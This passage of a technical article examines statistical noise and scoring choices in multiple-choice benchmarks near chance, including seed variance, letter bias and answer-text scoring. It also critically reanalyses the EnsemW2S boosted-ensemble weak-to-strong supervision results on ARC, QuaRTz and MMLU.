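- **Dropping noisy subjects.** The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios ranked the text collections correctly 2.6 points more often than the full test. Ten of the 20 subjects with the most labeling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but chance alone would put about seven there.
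- **Averaging final checkpoints.** For the average of all 30 tests, the share of correct rankings rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU it rose by only 0.1 points, from above 90%.
- **Scoring the probability of the right answer's text.** This raised the ratio on ARC-Challenge from 6.6 to 44.8, and the share of rankings that models with 150 million parameters got right from 83% to 95%.

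Adding questions reduced checkpoint noise up to about 1,000 questions, but on some tests it helped much less after that. A set of more than 30,000 machine-written questions had more checkpoint noise than 300 of ARC's easier questions. Adding questions averages out errors that are independent from question to question, but not a change that affects many answers at once, such as a new preference for one kind of option.

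### When a significant difference is only a lucky run

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured how often a significant difference between two models comes from a lucky training run rather than a better method. They took a kind of neural network that was common before today's language models and trained it 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, such as finding the names of people and places in text. They labeled half the runs as method A and half as method B, though both used the same code and settings.

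When two methods perform equally well, a valid test should find a significant difference between them at most 5% of the time. With one training run of each method, a standard test on the questions found a significant difference in 11% to 34% of comparisons, depending on the task. The test correctly accounted for the limited number of questions, but not for random variation between training runs.

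Choosing the best of 50 runs by their scores on separate validation data hardly helped. The false positive rate was still 9% to 29%, because a run's validation score was only weakly related to its test score. Comparing the average of 25 runs of A with the average of 25 runs of B lowered the rate to about 5%.

Averaging a few runs reduces the noise, but not enough to detect small gains. On the noisiest task, two single runs of the same method differed by at most 4.3 points in 95% of comparisons. That limit fell to 2.4 points for averages of three runs and 1.0 point for averages of 20.

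None of these tasks resembles a four-option test near chance, so the exact rates do not apply to one. But on MMLU with letters, if two runs guess independently, a difference of about one point is significant in a paired test. Pairs of seeds from Madaan and colleagues would differ by more than that about a fifth of the time.

### Fine-tuning the same model again

Weak-to-strong experiments usually fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Several measurements from 2026 show that scores can still vary widely between fine-tuned copies, even though the copies, unlike models trained from scratch, all start with the same knowledge.

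In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. None of the changes they had tried to the data or training recipe moved a single run's score by as much as that 7.7-point range.

The test included logic problems whose answers were true, false or unknown. For these, the paper reports the average of the three classes' success rates, for which chance is 33.3%. Runs with three different seeds scored 56.2%, 35.6% and 54.0%, so one fell almost to chance. The paper attributes such swings to a shift in preferred answers. In one case, changing the seed reduced a model's accuracy on "true" problems from 84.7% to 17.3%, with little change in the other classes, because the model had started to answer "unknown" instead. The low-scoring run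 also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore be unrelated to reasoning ability.

Three runs are too few to say how common such a failure is. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that if the true standard deviation is 4.4, detecting a 3.2-point effect with 90% power would take about 40 seeds per method.

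Two-class tasks show similar shifts. *Persuasion Index* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, with ten seeds on each of several datasets. On one dataset, accuracy averaged 51.0% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, but the share of positive examples that the model recognized had a standard deviation of 25.6 points. The models differed widely in how often they answered "yes", but this hardly affected their accuracy. On another dataset, accuracy averaged 54.0% but varied by 10.8 points, far more than the one-point gains that near-chance studies often report.

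Wrong training labels may make scores vary more between seeds, which is a concern when a student model learns from a weak supervisor. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 on a classification task after randomly flipping 40% of the labels. With one seed the model lost no accuracy, with another it lost 11%, and with a third it failed completely. Random flips are a simplification, since a real supervisor's mistakes follow patterns that a student can learn.

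More training data can reduce the variation between seeds. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across two seeds when models were trained on 20% of the data. With all of the data, four seeds scored between 86.8% and 86.9%. The standard error from sampling 1,065 test questions at that accuracy is about 1.0 points, ten times the range of the four scores.

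### Error over seeds and error over questions

Researchers often repeat an experiment with three seeds and report the variation between the scores as the error. All three models answer the same questions, so if those questions happen to suit them, every score rises equally and the reported error does not include this effect.

In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a small Gemma model trained with three seeds averaged 32.8% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 0.6 points for the average, which would put the score 13 standard errors above chance. But the test has only 198 questions, and for one model with this accuracy the question-sampling error is 3.3 points. If the deviation between seeds really is 1.0, averaging the three runs only reduces the combined error to about 3.2 points. That puts the score about 2.4 standard errors above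 chance, which is still significant but far less certain. Using thirty seeds would reduce the seed error to 0.2 points but leave the combined error at 3.2.

The seed error estimates how much scores would vary across training runs on these 198 questions, and the question error estimates how much these trained models' scores would vary across other sets of 198 questions of the same kind. A claim that a training method improves scientific knowledge covers new runs and new questions, so it needs both. The errors that Agrawal and colleagues report for their ensembles are seed errors, computed from three seeds. Question error can be ignored only when the listed questions are all that matters, as in Wang's example of a driving test with a published list of questions.

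To compare two methods, a researcher can average each question's results over each method's seeds, subtract one method's average from the other's, and calculate the paired standard error from these differences. This covers question-sampling noise and the seed noise that varies independently between questions. It doesn't fully cover changes that affect many questions at once, like the collapse of the Greek model's logic score. To include those, the researcher can add the squared seed error of the difference to the squared paired standard error, then take the square root. This slightly overestimates the error because it counts some of the seed noise twice, but with three seeds the larger problem is that a rare failed run may not have appeared.

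## Whether a chance score hides knowledge

More seeds and questions make a score more precise, but they can't show whether a model at 25% lacks the knowledge or just can't express it in the form the test requires. To find out, researchers keep the model and questions the same and change how they score the answers. On 1,000 of ARC's easier questions, for example, Pythia-6.7B scores 24.9% with one standard method and 72.6% with another.

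### Letters or answer texts

Both figures come from *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), which compared the two methods on 15 models and ten tests. Letter scoring, the usual MMLU method, includes lettered options in the prompt. In answer-text scoring, or the "cloze" format, the prompt contains only the question, such as what the Earth's core is mostly made of. A program then computes how likely the model is to continue with each of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz".

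Letter scoring is harder for a model than answer-text scoring because the model has to connect each letter with the text beside it. Answer-text scoring only requires the model to continue a text, as it learned to do in pretraining. But answer-text scoring fails on options such as "none of the above" because the prompt leaves out the other options.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, letters | ARC-Challenge, texts | MMLU, letters | MMLU, texts |
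|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.1 | 31.4 | 26.5 | 31.1 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 26.6 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 37.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 46.2 | 44.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 79.3 | 57.1 | 66.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 60.7 |

Eight of the 15 models scored between 24% and 28% on ARC-Challenge when scored by answer letter, but between 31% and 50% when scored by answer text. The strongest models scored higher by letter than by text, so answer-text scoring hides much of what they know.

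A model can cross from one group to the other during training. OLMo-7B-0424's letter score on MMLU stayed at chance for about 400 billion tokens, while its answer-text score was already informative. The letter score then climbed past the answer-text score, which levelled off. Someone who saw only the letter scores might have concluded that the model had suddenly begun to learn MMLU's 57 subjects.

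Fine-tuning can mislead in the same way. A student model whose accuracy rises from 27% to 35% when scored by answer letters may have learned how to answer with a letter without learning any new science. Scoring it by the answer texts before and after training would help show whether it learned any science.

The format also changes the gap between supervisor and ceiling in the PGR. If Pythia-6.7B were the supervisor and Llama3-8B the ceiling, the gap on ARC-Challenge would be 52.7 points when scored by answer letters and 12.5 points when scored by answer texts.

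Gu and colleagues recommend scoring every model both ways and keeping the higher score. This lets weak and strong models appear in one table but biases scores slightly upward. If a model guesses independently under both methods, the higher of its two ARC-Challenge scores will average 25.7%.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, follows the same rule but scores MMLU only by letters, because all the models it compares do much better that way. The models that still fail at the letter format are mainly small models and early checkpoints, which also produce most near-chance scores.

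### Correcting for length and familiarity

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers are at a disadvantage. If a model gives every token a probability of 50%, a two-token answer gets 25% and a six-token answer 1.6%. Gu and colleagues compared four ways to score an answer text:

- **No correction:** ln P(answer | question)
- **Per token:** the same logarithm divided by the number of tokens in the answer
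- **Per character:** the same logarithm divided by the number of characters
- **Relative to the bare prompt:** ln [P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:")]

The last version measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, which helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase. A model may write "whirlpool bath" less often than "bathtub", but a question about whirlpool baths will raise the probability of "whirlpool bath" much more than that of "bathtub".

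On OpenBookQA, a four-option test with 500 questions, Pythia-1B scores 20.2% when options are ranked by uncorrected log-probability, 28.6% when the log-probability is divided by the option's length in characters, 30.4% when it is divided by length in tokens, and 40.4% when it is compared with the option's log-probability after a bare prompt. Blind guessing would score 20.2% or lower less than 1% of the time, so the uncorrected method makes the model look worse than guessing. On ARC-Challenge, the same model's score ranges from 26.1%, which is indistinguishable from chance, to 31.4%, which is clearly above chance, depending on the method.

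No version is best on every test. On ARC's easier questions, the version that doubled the OpenBookQA score gives Pythia-1B its lowest result, 56.5%, compared with 63.4% for per-character scoring. A researcher who tries all four versions and reports the highest score is again picking the best of several noisy scores. Gu and colleagues avoid this by always using the same version for a given test.

A correction can also raise a score for reasons unrelated to knowledge. On the yes-or-no test BoolQ, dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of characters raises Pythia-1B's score from 56.6% to 61.1%. Gu and colleagues attribute this gain to spelling, because "yes" has one more character than "no" and the division therefore favors it.

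Under answer-text scoring, a model that doesn't know the answers won't necessarily score 25%. If the right answers in a test tend to be longer or more common phrases than the wrong ones, a model can beat 25% without using the question. Scoring the options after only the word "Answer:", with the question removed, gives a better baseline than 25%.

Agrawal and colleagues scored Pythia-70M on ARC using the text of the answers, so difficulty with answer letters cannot explain its 25% score. A different correction might still change the result.

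### Preferences for letters and positions

If one letter is correct more often than the others, a model that favors that letter scores higher. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured such preferences in 20 models. On 1,000 MMLU questions with correct answers split evenly among A, B, C and D, Llama-30B picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D.

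*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani et al., 2024) also tested Llama2-7B with every correct answer moved to the same position. The model scored 41.8% on the original test and 66.4% when the correct answers were all at A, but 23.4%, about what guessing would give, when they were all at D.

A strong bias toward one letter can hide even complete knowledge. Suppose a model's probability for each letter is proportional to a letter weight times a text weight. The letter weight is 7 for C and 1 for every other letter. On every question, the text weight is 2 for the right text and 1 for each wrong one. If the right text is beside A, then A gets 1 × 2 = 2 and C gets 7 × 1 = 7, so the model answers C. It does the same wherever the right text appears, so it scores 25% on a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, even though it always gives the right text the highest text weight.

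The two papers disagree about the cause. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 lost most of its preference when they removed the letters from the options, but kept it when they put the letters in a random order. They concluded that models mainly favor certain letters and only sometimes certain positions. Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the reordering with 11 models. The imbalance grew by 15 points in one model and shrank by 9 in another, and they considered the test inconclusive.

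Changing the option symbols can lower accuracy as much as moving the answers. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced A to D with $, &, # and @ on the full MMLU. Llama2-7B fell from 41.8% to 26.2%, and phi-2, another small model, from 54.5% to 31.9%. Larger models lost less. Llama2-70B, for example, fell from 65.4% to 57.9%. The questions and answer options stayed the same, so the small models' low scores do not reflect a lack of knowledge.

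Their experiment with shuffled options is weaker evidence. It used 300 questions from three MMLU subjects, after editing options such as "all of the above" that depend on their position. Llama2-7B fell from 29.3% to 24.3%, and the chat version of Llama2-13B rose from 31.7% to 37.6%. If shuffling made a model guess again, the difference would have a standard error of nearly 4 points, so both changes are only about 1.5 standard errors. The largest change, a loss of 8.3 points for Yi-6B, is 2.1 standard errors, and one such result among 11 models is not surprising. The experiment does show that reordering the options can move a score near 30% by five or six points, many times the gains that near-chance studies report.

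### Averaging over option orders

Researchers can remove these preferences by asking each question with its options in several orders. The smallest complete set rotates the options through four orders, so that each text appears once beside each letter. Researchers then average the four probabilities for each text. In the example above, the right text averages 34% and each wrong one 22%, so the model's score rises from 25% to 100%. A model that only favors a letter gains nothing, because every text appears beside that letter once.

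Real gains are smaller but still large. With no solved examples in the prompt, Falcon-7B scored 24.7% on MMLU and 24.9% on ARC-Challenge, and almost never got a question right when the answer was D. Averaging over four answer orders raised the scores to 33.3% and 36.0%. Across all 20 models, Zheng and colleagues report average gains of 4.9 points on MMLU and 5.7 on ARC-Challenge.

Running each question in four orders takes four times as much computing, so Zheng and colleagues also devised a shortcut. They rotate the options for only 5% of the questions and average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the four orders. Each option's text appears beside each letter once, so the texts add the same amount to every letter's average, and the differences between the averages measure the model's bias toward particular letters. For the other 95% of the questions, they divide each letter's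 probability by the estimated bias toward that letter.

The shortcut raised Falcon-7B only to 27.0% on MMLU and 27.8% on ARC-Challenge, so a fixed preference for certain letters seems to explain only part of the gain from full averaging. Letter preferences that vary between questions may explain some of the rest, and so may an ensemble effect, since averaging combines four imperfect answers to each question. Zheng and colleagues compare averaging to a "mixture of experts". A researcher who averages over orders for a new method but not for the old one would credit the new method with the gain from averaging.

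The two research groups' results for Falcon-7B show how far one model's score can move. Every prompt in this table had five solved examples:

| How Falcon-7B's answer was scored | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Letters (Gu and colleagues) | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Letters (Zheng and colleagues) | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Texts, with unlettered options in the prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 34.7 | 34.0 |
| Letters, averaged over four orders (Zheng and colleagues) | 38.3 | 36.2 |
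| Texts, with no options in the prompt (Gu and colleagues) | 49.7 | 42.1 |

The chance-corrected ARC-Challenge score rises from 3% in the first row to 33% in the last. Prompts and length corrections differ between the groups, so small differences between rows mean little.

Alzahrani and colleagues recommend a compromise: show the model all the options, but score the text of each option instead of its letter. This reduced letter preferences in most models but also lowered MMLU accuracy by 4 to 17 points, so a less biased method does not always measure a model's knowledge better.

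### The probability of the right answer

Even in a suitable format, accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability, so it doesn't change when the right answer moves from a distant fourth to a close second. Continuous scores use the probabilities themselves. One is the probability of the right answer among everything the model might write next, and another is the right answer's share of the four options' combined probability.

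The raw probability of the right letter can rise for reasons unrelated to the question. Suppose a model gives the four letters only 4% of its probability, with 0.9% on the right one and 1.1% on a wrong one. After training, it has learned to answer with a letter and gives the four letters 96%, with 21.6% on the right one and 26.4% on the same wrong one. The right letter's probability has grown 24-fold, but its share of the four letters' total is still 22.5%, and the model's answer is still wrong. Token accuracy has a similar weakness, because it can rise while option accuracy stays at chance.

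The share of probability on the right option avoids this problem, but a higher share doesn't always mean higher accuracy. A model that gives the right option 35% on every question and one wrong option 40% has an accuracy of zero, while a model that gives the right option only 26% and splits the rest evenly among the wrong ones has an accuracy of 100%.

The main advantage of continuous scores is that they are less noisy. If the right option's share averages 25% and varies between questions with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error on ARC-Challenge is 0.15 points, compared with 1.3 for accuracy. But in the noise measurements described earlier, the benefit was large for answer texts on ARC-Challenge and slight for letters on MMLU. If a model has not learned to use the letters, their probabilities contain little information about its knowledge, however precisely a researcher measures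 them.

### Sudden jumps and wrong options

Continuous scores became important in a debate about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that these jumps can be artifacts of the metric, because accuracy may jump while the probability of the right answer rises steadily. Small tests also make progress look sudden, because a gradual gain is hard to distinguish from noise until it is large enough.

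Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that some continuous scores follow training compute less closely than others. They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated the correlation between score and training compute for each question. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the raw probability of the right answer. This fell to only 40% when the score was that probability as a share of the total for all the options, and lower still when it was accuracy.

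The decline comes from the wrong options, whose probabilities also change as models grow, by different amounts on different questions. A larger model may assign more probability to the right answer but increase the probability of a plausible wrong option even more. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the options' probabilities and the truth, had the same problem as the share. The raw probability of the right answer is the most predictable of these scores, but it doesn't show whether the right answer is more probable than the wrong options, which determines the answer the model gives.

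Continuous scores can swing as sharply as accuracy. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, built tests in which the solved examples suggest a wrong pattern. In one, the answers to a list of arithmetic problems are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the next problem breaks the sequence. OLMo3-32B got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. They found similar swings when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.

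These swings are far larger than the checkpoint noise of a point or two on ordinary benchmarks. Merging five neighboring checkpoints into one model reduced but did not eliminate them. The swings show that a sudden change can be real and not just an effect of counting answers as right or wrong.

The finding is a limited objection to the 2023 argument. Wen and colleagues designed the tests to contain a strong wrong answer, and the same models' scores were stable on ten common datasets. Their continuous score also subtracts the probability of the wrong answer, which Schaeffer and colleagues had already found hard to predict. The right answer's raw probability may therefore have risen smoothly even though the score swung.

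Stable scores on common tests can also hide differences between checkpoints. Wen and colleagues used their own tests to choose one checkpoint that handled the tempting patterns well and another that handled them badly. After the same training in mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA and the second 29.8%. If their errors were independent, the 6.5-point gap is about two standard errors on all 448 questions, or 1.4 on the Diamond subset.

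When a continuous score rises but accuracy does not, the margin on each question helps explain why. The margin is the log probability of the right option minus that of the most probable wrong option, and accuracy is the share of questions with a positive margin. If margins are rising toward zero on many questions, further training in the same direction would turn wrong answers into right ones. If they are rising only on questions the model already gets right, accuracy will stay flat however long the trend continues. When a margin is very close to zero, a different batch size or type of graphics processor can change the answer, as Gu and colleagues point out.

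## Boosted ensembles on ARC, QuaRTz and MMLU reworked

Agrawal and colleagues try to improve student models by improving their supervisors. Their method, EnsemW2S, boosts a small model into an ensemble of up to five models, which then labels the students' training data. They posted the paper in 2024, revised it in 2025, and published it in 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a language-processing conference. All three versions contain the same three-seed tables for the Pythia models, and most of the scores in them are close to chance.

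### Boosting one token at a time

Most boosting methods reweight whole examples. EnsemW2S reweights the individual tokens of the correct answers:

1. The researchers give every answer token in the labeled training questions the same weight. They also measure ε_pre, the share of these tokens that the model gets wrong before any training.
2. They draw tokens at random in proportion to their weights, put them back into the answers they came from, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the small model on the drawn tokens only.
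3. They add up the weights of the tokens that this new model gets wrong. If the total, ε, is at least as large as ε_pre, they stop.
4. Otherwise the model joins the ensemble with a voting weight α. They multiply the weight of every token it missed by e^α, rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

To label a new question, the ensemble adds up its members' next-token probabilities, each multiplied by that member's α, and draws a token from the result. It repeats this until the answer is complete. On a multiple-choice test, the label is the option that best fits this answer.

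Step 4 multiplies the missed tokens' weight ε by e^α, which by the formula for α equals (1 − ε)/ε × ε_pre/(1 − ε_pre). Their weight becomes (1 − ε) × ε_pre/(1 − ε_pre), while the other tokens keep their weight of 1 − ε. After rescaling, the missed tokens therefore carry exactly ε_pre of the total weight, however few they are. If the untrained model misses 90% of the tokens and the trained one only 1%, that 1% will carry 90% of the weight in the next model's training.

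This seems to have happened with the Pythia models. On ARC, the average α for a single Pythia-70M is 10.73. If that number follows the formula, the model had nearly memorized its training answers. Even if it had missed 99% of the tokens before training, it would have missed only about 0.2% of them afterwards. It missed 87% of the test questions. The second model would then have trained mainly on the few training tokens that the first still missed.

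The voting weights also came out nearly equal. With three rounds, α is 10.68 instead of 10.73. Agrawal and colleagues changed the standard formula to avoid this, but the new formula has much the same effect for the Pythia models.

### Fourteen of fifteen pairs

In the main ARC experiment, a Pythia supervisor trains on a random half of the training questions and labels the other half, and a larger Pythia model learns from those labels alone. Six model sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, give 15 pairs of supervisor and student. In 14 of them, the student scored higher with labels from an ensemble than with labels from a single supervisor. The average gain was 0.43 percentage points, or about five questions on a test set of 1,172, the size implied by the published percentages.

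The 15 pairs are not independent, so a sign test is unreliable here, even though its result looks highly significant. The test treats the pairs as independent coin tosses, and 14 or more of 15 tosses would land the same way only about once in a thousand tries.

If the two students in a pair disagree on 10% of the questions, question-sampling noise alone gives their difference a standard error of about 0.9 points in a single run, twice the average gain. All the students answered the same questions, so averaging over 15 pairs reduces this error only to the extent that the pairs err on different ones. If the test happens to contain questions that suit students taught by ensembles, all 15 gains rise together.

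The pairs also share supervisors. The same three Pythia-70M runs supervise the first three students in the table, and the supervisors come in only five model sizes. The average gain is 0.19 points for 70M supervisors, 0.35 for 160M, 0.64 for 410M, 0.71 for 1B and 0.77 for 1.4B. All five averages are positive, but a two-sided sign test on five positive results out of five gives a p-value of 0.0625.

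The average gains grow with supervisor size, which is some evidence for a real effect. A supervisor at chance provides almost no useful signal, so boosting should help more as supervisors improve. But the students also get larger as the supervisors do, so supervisor size may not be the cause.

### Which round counts

In the first version, Agrawal and colleagues write that they ran five rounds and picked the best one for their plots. In the ACL version, they say they used validation data to decide how many models to combine. The numbers in the three-seed tables are the same in both versions, so it is unclear which description applies to them.

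If they picked the rounds by test score, luck could explain much of the gain. The three-seed averages have a typical standard error of 0.27 points across seeds. If boosting had no effect and the rounds varied independently by that much, the best of four later rounds would beat the first by 0.28 points on average, about two thirds of the observed 0.43. The first version also lists a single run for each pair, with an average gain of 0.76 points. The same calculation for single runs gives 0.48 points, again nearly two thirds of the gain. If they picked the rounds on validation data, this bias disappears.

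The tables also list the round used for each pair, such as round five for 70M supervising 1B, and these rounds are identical in all four Pythia experiments, which cover two datasets with two ways of splitting each. If the rounds had been chosen separately for each experiment, they would almost never agree on all 15 pairs. The researchers may have picked each pair's round once and reused it, in which case selection inflates the results of at most one experiment. They may also have copied the row labels from one table to the next.

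For another dataset, the first version lists the score of every round, so the effect of choosing can be measured. SciQ is a set of science exam questions, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions about whether a given answer is correct. They ran ten rounds for each of ten pairs of GPT-2 and Qwen1.5 models. These are the average gains over the first round, in points:

| SciQ experiment | Best of rounds 2 to 10 | Average of rounds 2 to 10 |
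|---|---|---|
| Random split | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Supervisor trained on easy questions, student on hard ones | 1.4 | 0.3 |

On the random split, more than half of the gain remains without selecting the best round, but on the harder split almost all of it comes from that selection. Some later rounds scored below the first, although Agrawal and colleagues write that every later round beat it. When GPT-2 Large supervised Qwen1.5-1.8B on the random split, the student scored 74.9% after one round and lower after six of the nine later rounds. Its best round reached 76.6%, 1.7 points above the first, but the later rounds averaged 0.8 points below the first.

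### Better tokens without better labels

Boosting is supposed to help the student by way of the labels. The tables include the supervisor's accuracy on the questions it labeled, so each link in this chain can be checked. The next table gives the average changes over the 15 Pythia pairs, in points:

| Experiment | Supervisor's token accuracy | Accuracy of the labels | Student's token accuracy | Student's option accuracy | Students that improved |
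|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random split | +4.2 | +0.3 | +0.04 | +0.43 | 14 of 15 |
| ARC, easy to hard | +2.7 | +0.3 | 0.00 | +0.48 | 14 of 15 |
| QuaRTz, random split | +4.9 | 0.0 | +0.29 | +1.43 | 15 of 15 |
| QuaRTz, easy to hard | +3.7 | −0.8 | −0.05 | +0.83 | 13 of 15 |

Supervisors clearly got better at predicting tokens. Three rounds of boosting raised Pythia-70M's token accuracy on ARC from 13.28% to 17.93%, far more than the seed errors could explain. Its option accuracy went from 25.31% to 24.75%, so it still chose between the options no better than chance. A model can raise its token accuracy just by learning common answer words, but this does not help it choose, because the wrong options use similar words. In the first version, Agrawal and colleagues compare supervisors by token error because they consider it more precise. It is, but on a multiple-choice test the student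 learns from the options the supervisor chooses.

The labels hardly changed. On the random ARC split, the percentages are consistent with a set of 559 labeled questions, so a gain of 0.3 points is fewer than two additional correct labels. In the last experiment, boosting made the labels less accurate in 12 of 15 pairs, but 13 students improved. If these gains are real, they do not come from more correct labels. An ensemble's mistakes may be less consistent and therefore harder for a student to imitate, but the tables can't be used to test this.

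The students' own token accuracy barely changed in three of the four experiments, as would be expected if the rounds were picked for their option accuracy and boosting otherwise had little effect. But on the random QuaRTz split, all five students taught by Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B improved on both measures, by 0.2 to 3.3 points in option accuracy and 0.5 to 1.3 points in token accuracy. The largest gain, from 55.7% to 59.0%, is about 26 questions out of 784. These five pairs are the best evidence for boosting among the Pythia results, and their supervisors all score well above the 50% chance level.

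On ARC, much of the students' accuracy cannot have come from their supervisors. Pythia-2.8B scored 30.9% after training on Pythia-70M's labels, which were right about as often as random ones. That accuracy presumably came from pretraining. The Pythia tables have no scores for students before fine-tuning, but Gu and colleagues measured 31.4% for the untuned Pythia-1B, scoring by answer text. This is slightly higher than its ceiling of 31.1% here. The prompts and length corrections may differ, but training on a few hundred ARC questions seems to add little for this model even when the labels are true, so better supervision has little room to help.

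### When the recovered gap misleads

One of the 15 students did worse on the random ARC split with boosting, and its PGR went up. The supervisor, Pythia-70M, scored 25.31%. The ceiling, Pythia-160M trained on true labels, scored only 24.12%. The student scored 24.46% with the single supervisor and 24.23% with the ensemble:

PGR before = (24.46 − 25.31) / (24.12 − 25.31) = 0.71

PGR after = (24.23 − 25.31) / (24.12 − 25.31) = 0.91

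Because the ceiling is lower than the supervisor, the student approaches it by losing accuracy. All of these models were at chance, and the gap was 14 questions in the wrong direction, but a reader who saw only the ratios would think that boosting had closed most of the remaining gap.

When the supervisor trains on easy questions and the test consists of hard ones, the ratio can be even more misleading. On the hard ARC questions, Pythia-70M scored 22.5% and the ceiling for Pythia-410M was 19.28%. The student's score rose from 17.06% to 18.00%, still below both. Its PGR fell from 1.69 to 1.40, which makes the improvement look like a loss, and both values suggest that the student recovered more than the whole gap. The first version mentions PGRs of 100% and more on ARC and QuaRTz as a sign that the method can recover the whole gap. In its discussion of SciQ, it also calls the PGR "not very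 informative" because the values can be extremely large or negative.

A wrong ceiling distorts the PGR even more. For Pythia-2.8B on hard QuaRTz questions with Pythia-70M as the supervisor, the ceiling is 50.0% in the first version's single-run table but 70.2% in the table averaged over three seeds. Boosting raises the PGR from 0.40 to 0.90 with the lower ceiling and from 0 to 0.05 with the higher one, although the student's scores are nearly the same in both tables. In the ACL version, Agrawal and colleagues kept the single-run table but dropped its columns for supervisors and ceilings.

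### Hard questions chosen by a relative

Pythia-410M's ceiling of 19.28% is 4.5 standard errors below chance, so the model was not guessing. This is strange for a model trained on true answers. Every ceiling on the hard ARC questions except Pythia-2.8B's is distinguishably below chance.

The likely reason is how the researchers chose the questions. They trained Pythia-160M on part of the data, tested it on the rest, and rotated the parts until every question had an error rating. Questions with high ratings became the hard set. The other Pythia models were pretrained on the same text as Pythia-160M, so they probably favor the same wrong answers. Pythia-410M's score of 19.28% means, by the earlier formula for filtered tests, that it picks the filter's wrong option on about 42% of the questions, assuming it spreads its other answers evenly.

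All these models also assign low probability to the right answers to the hard questions. Pythia-70M predicted 8.2% of the tokens in those answers, compared with 13.3% on the random split, and the Pythia-2.8B students predicted about 36%, compared with 48%. Option accuracy depends on how probable the right answer's text is compared with the other options, so a set full of improbable right answers will push every model of this kind below 25%.

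All 30 student scores on the hard ARC questions, with or without boosting, are below the 25% expected from random guessing. The average gain of 0.48 points therefore brings the students closer to chance, which requires no new knowledge. Replacing 12% of the worst student's answers with random picks would raise its expected score from 17.06% to 18.00%, the same gain it got from the ensemble.

Pythia-410M's accuracy on hard questions also does not fit the experiment's description. The hard questions that supervisors label and those in the test are supposed to be random draws from one pool, but the model got 31.0% of the first group right and 18.8% of the second. Random sampling of questions would almost never produce a 12-point difference, so the labeling questions were probably easier for the model than the test questions.

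### Percent and percentage points

On the hard QuaRTz questions, the largest relative improvement in the single-run table is 7.8%, for Pythia-1.4B learning from Pythia-70M. Its accuracy rose from 47.19% to 50.89%, a gain of 3.70 percentage points, or 29 of 784 questions. The relative figure is 3.70/47.19 = 7.8%.

A one-point gain is a relative gain of 4% at an accuracy of 25%, but only 2% at 50% and 1.1% at 90%. Near chance, most of the starting score comes from lucky guesses, so relative gain is a poor measure of how much a model has improved. On QuaRTz, the chance-corrected score rises from −5.6% to 1.8%, and neither accuracy is distinguishable from chance. The same student gained 2.7 points over three seeds.

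Most of the headline figures in the first version are relative gains. "Up to 14%" on SciQ is a rise from 64.6% to 73.4%, or 8.8 points. On the hard ARC questions, the largest relative gain is 9.7%, for a student that went from 19.45% to 21.33%, or 22 more correct answers. The average relative gain on those questions is 4.4%, equal to 0.9 points in the single runs and 0.5 points over three seeds.

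In the ACL version, Agrawal and colleagues switched to absolute gains in the abstract and main results but kept relative gains in the appendix's QuaRTz table, using a percent sign for both. A reader who compares the 7.8% in the appendix with the 3.2% in the abstract would think that the smaller models gained more than twice as much, when the actual gains are 3.7 and 3.2 points.

### The larger Qwen models

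The abstract's figures come from newer models. Ensembles of Qwen2.5-3B supervise Qwen2.5-7B, which also trains on the supervisor's own correctly labeled questions. The table uses the random splits of ARC and QuaRTz. For the MMLU subjects, the models trained on Math-MC, a different set of multiple-choice mathematics problems.

| Test | Supervisor, single and ensemble | Gain in questions | Student, single and ensemble | Gain in questions | Ceiling |
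|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (1,172) | 54.02, 57.04 | 35 | 56.74, 58.70 | 23 | 59.39 |
| QuaRTz (784) | 81.25, 85.20 | 31 | 84.95, 88.10 | 25 | 88.78 |
| MMLU elementary mathematics (378) | 71.43, 73.28 | 7 | 73.91, 76.19 | 9 | 75.66 |
| MMLU high-school mathematics (270) | 50.00, 53.00 | 8 | 52.59, 53.70 | 3 | 54.00 |
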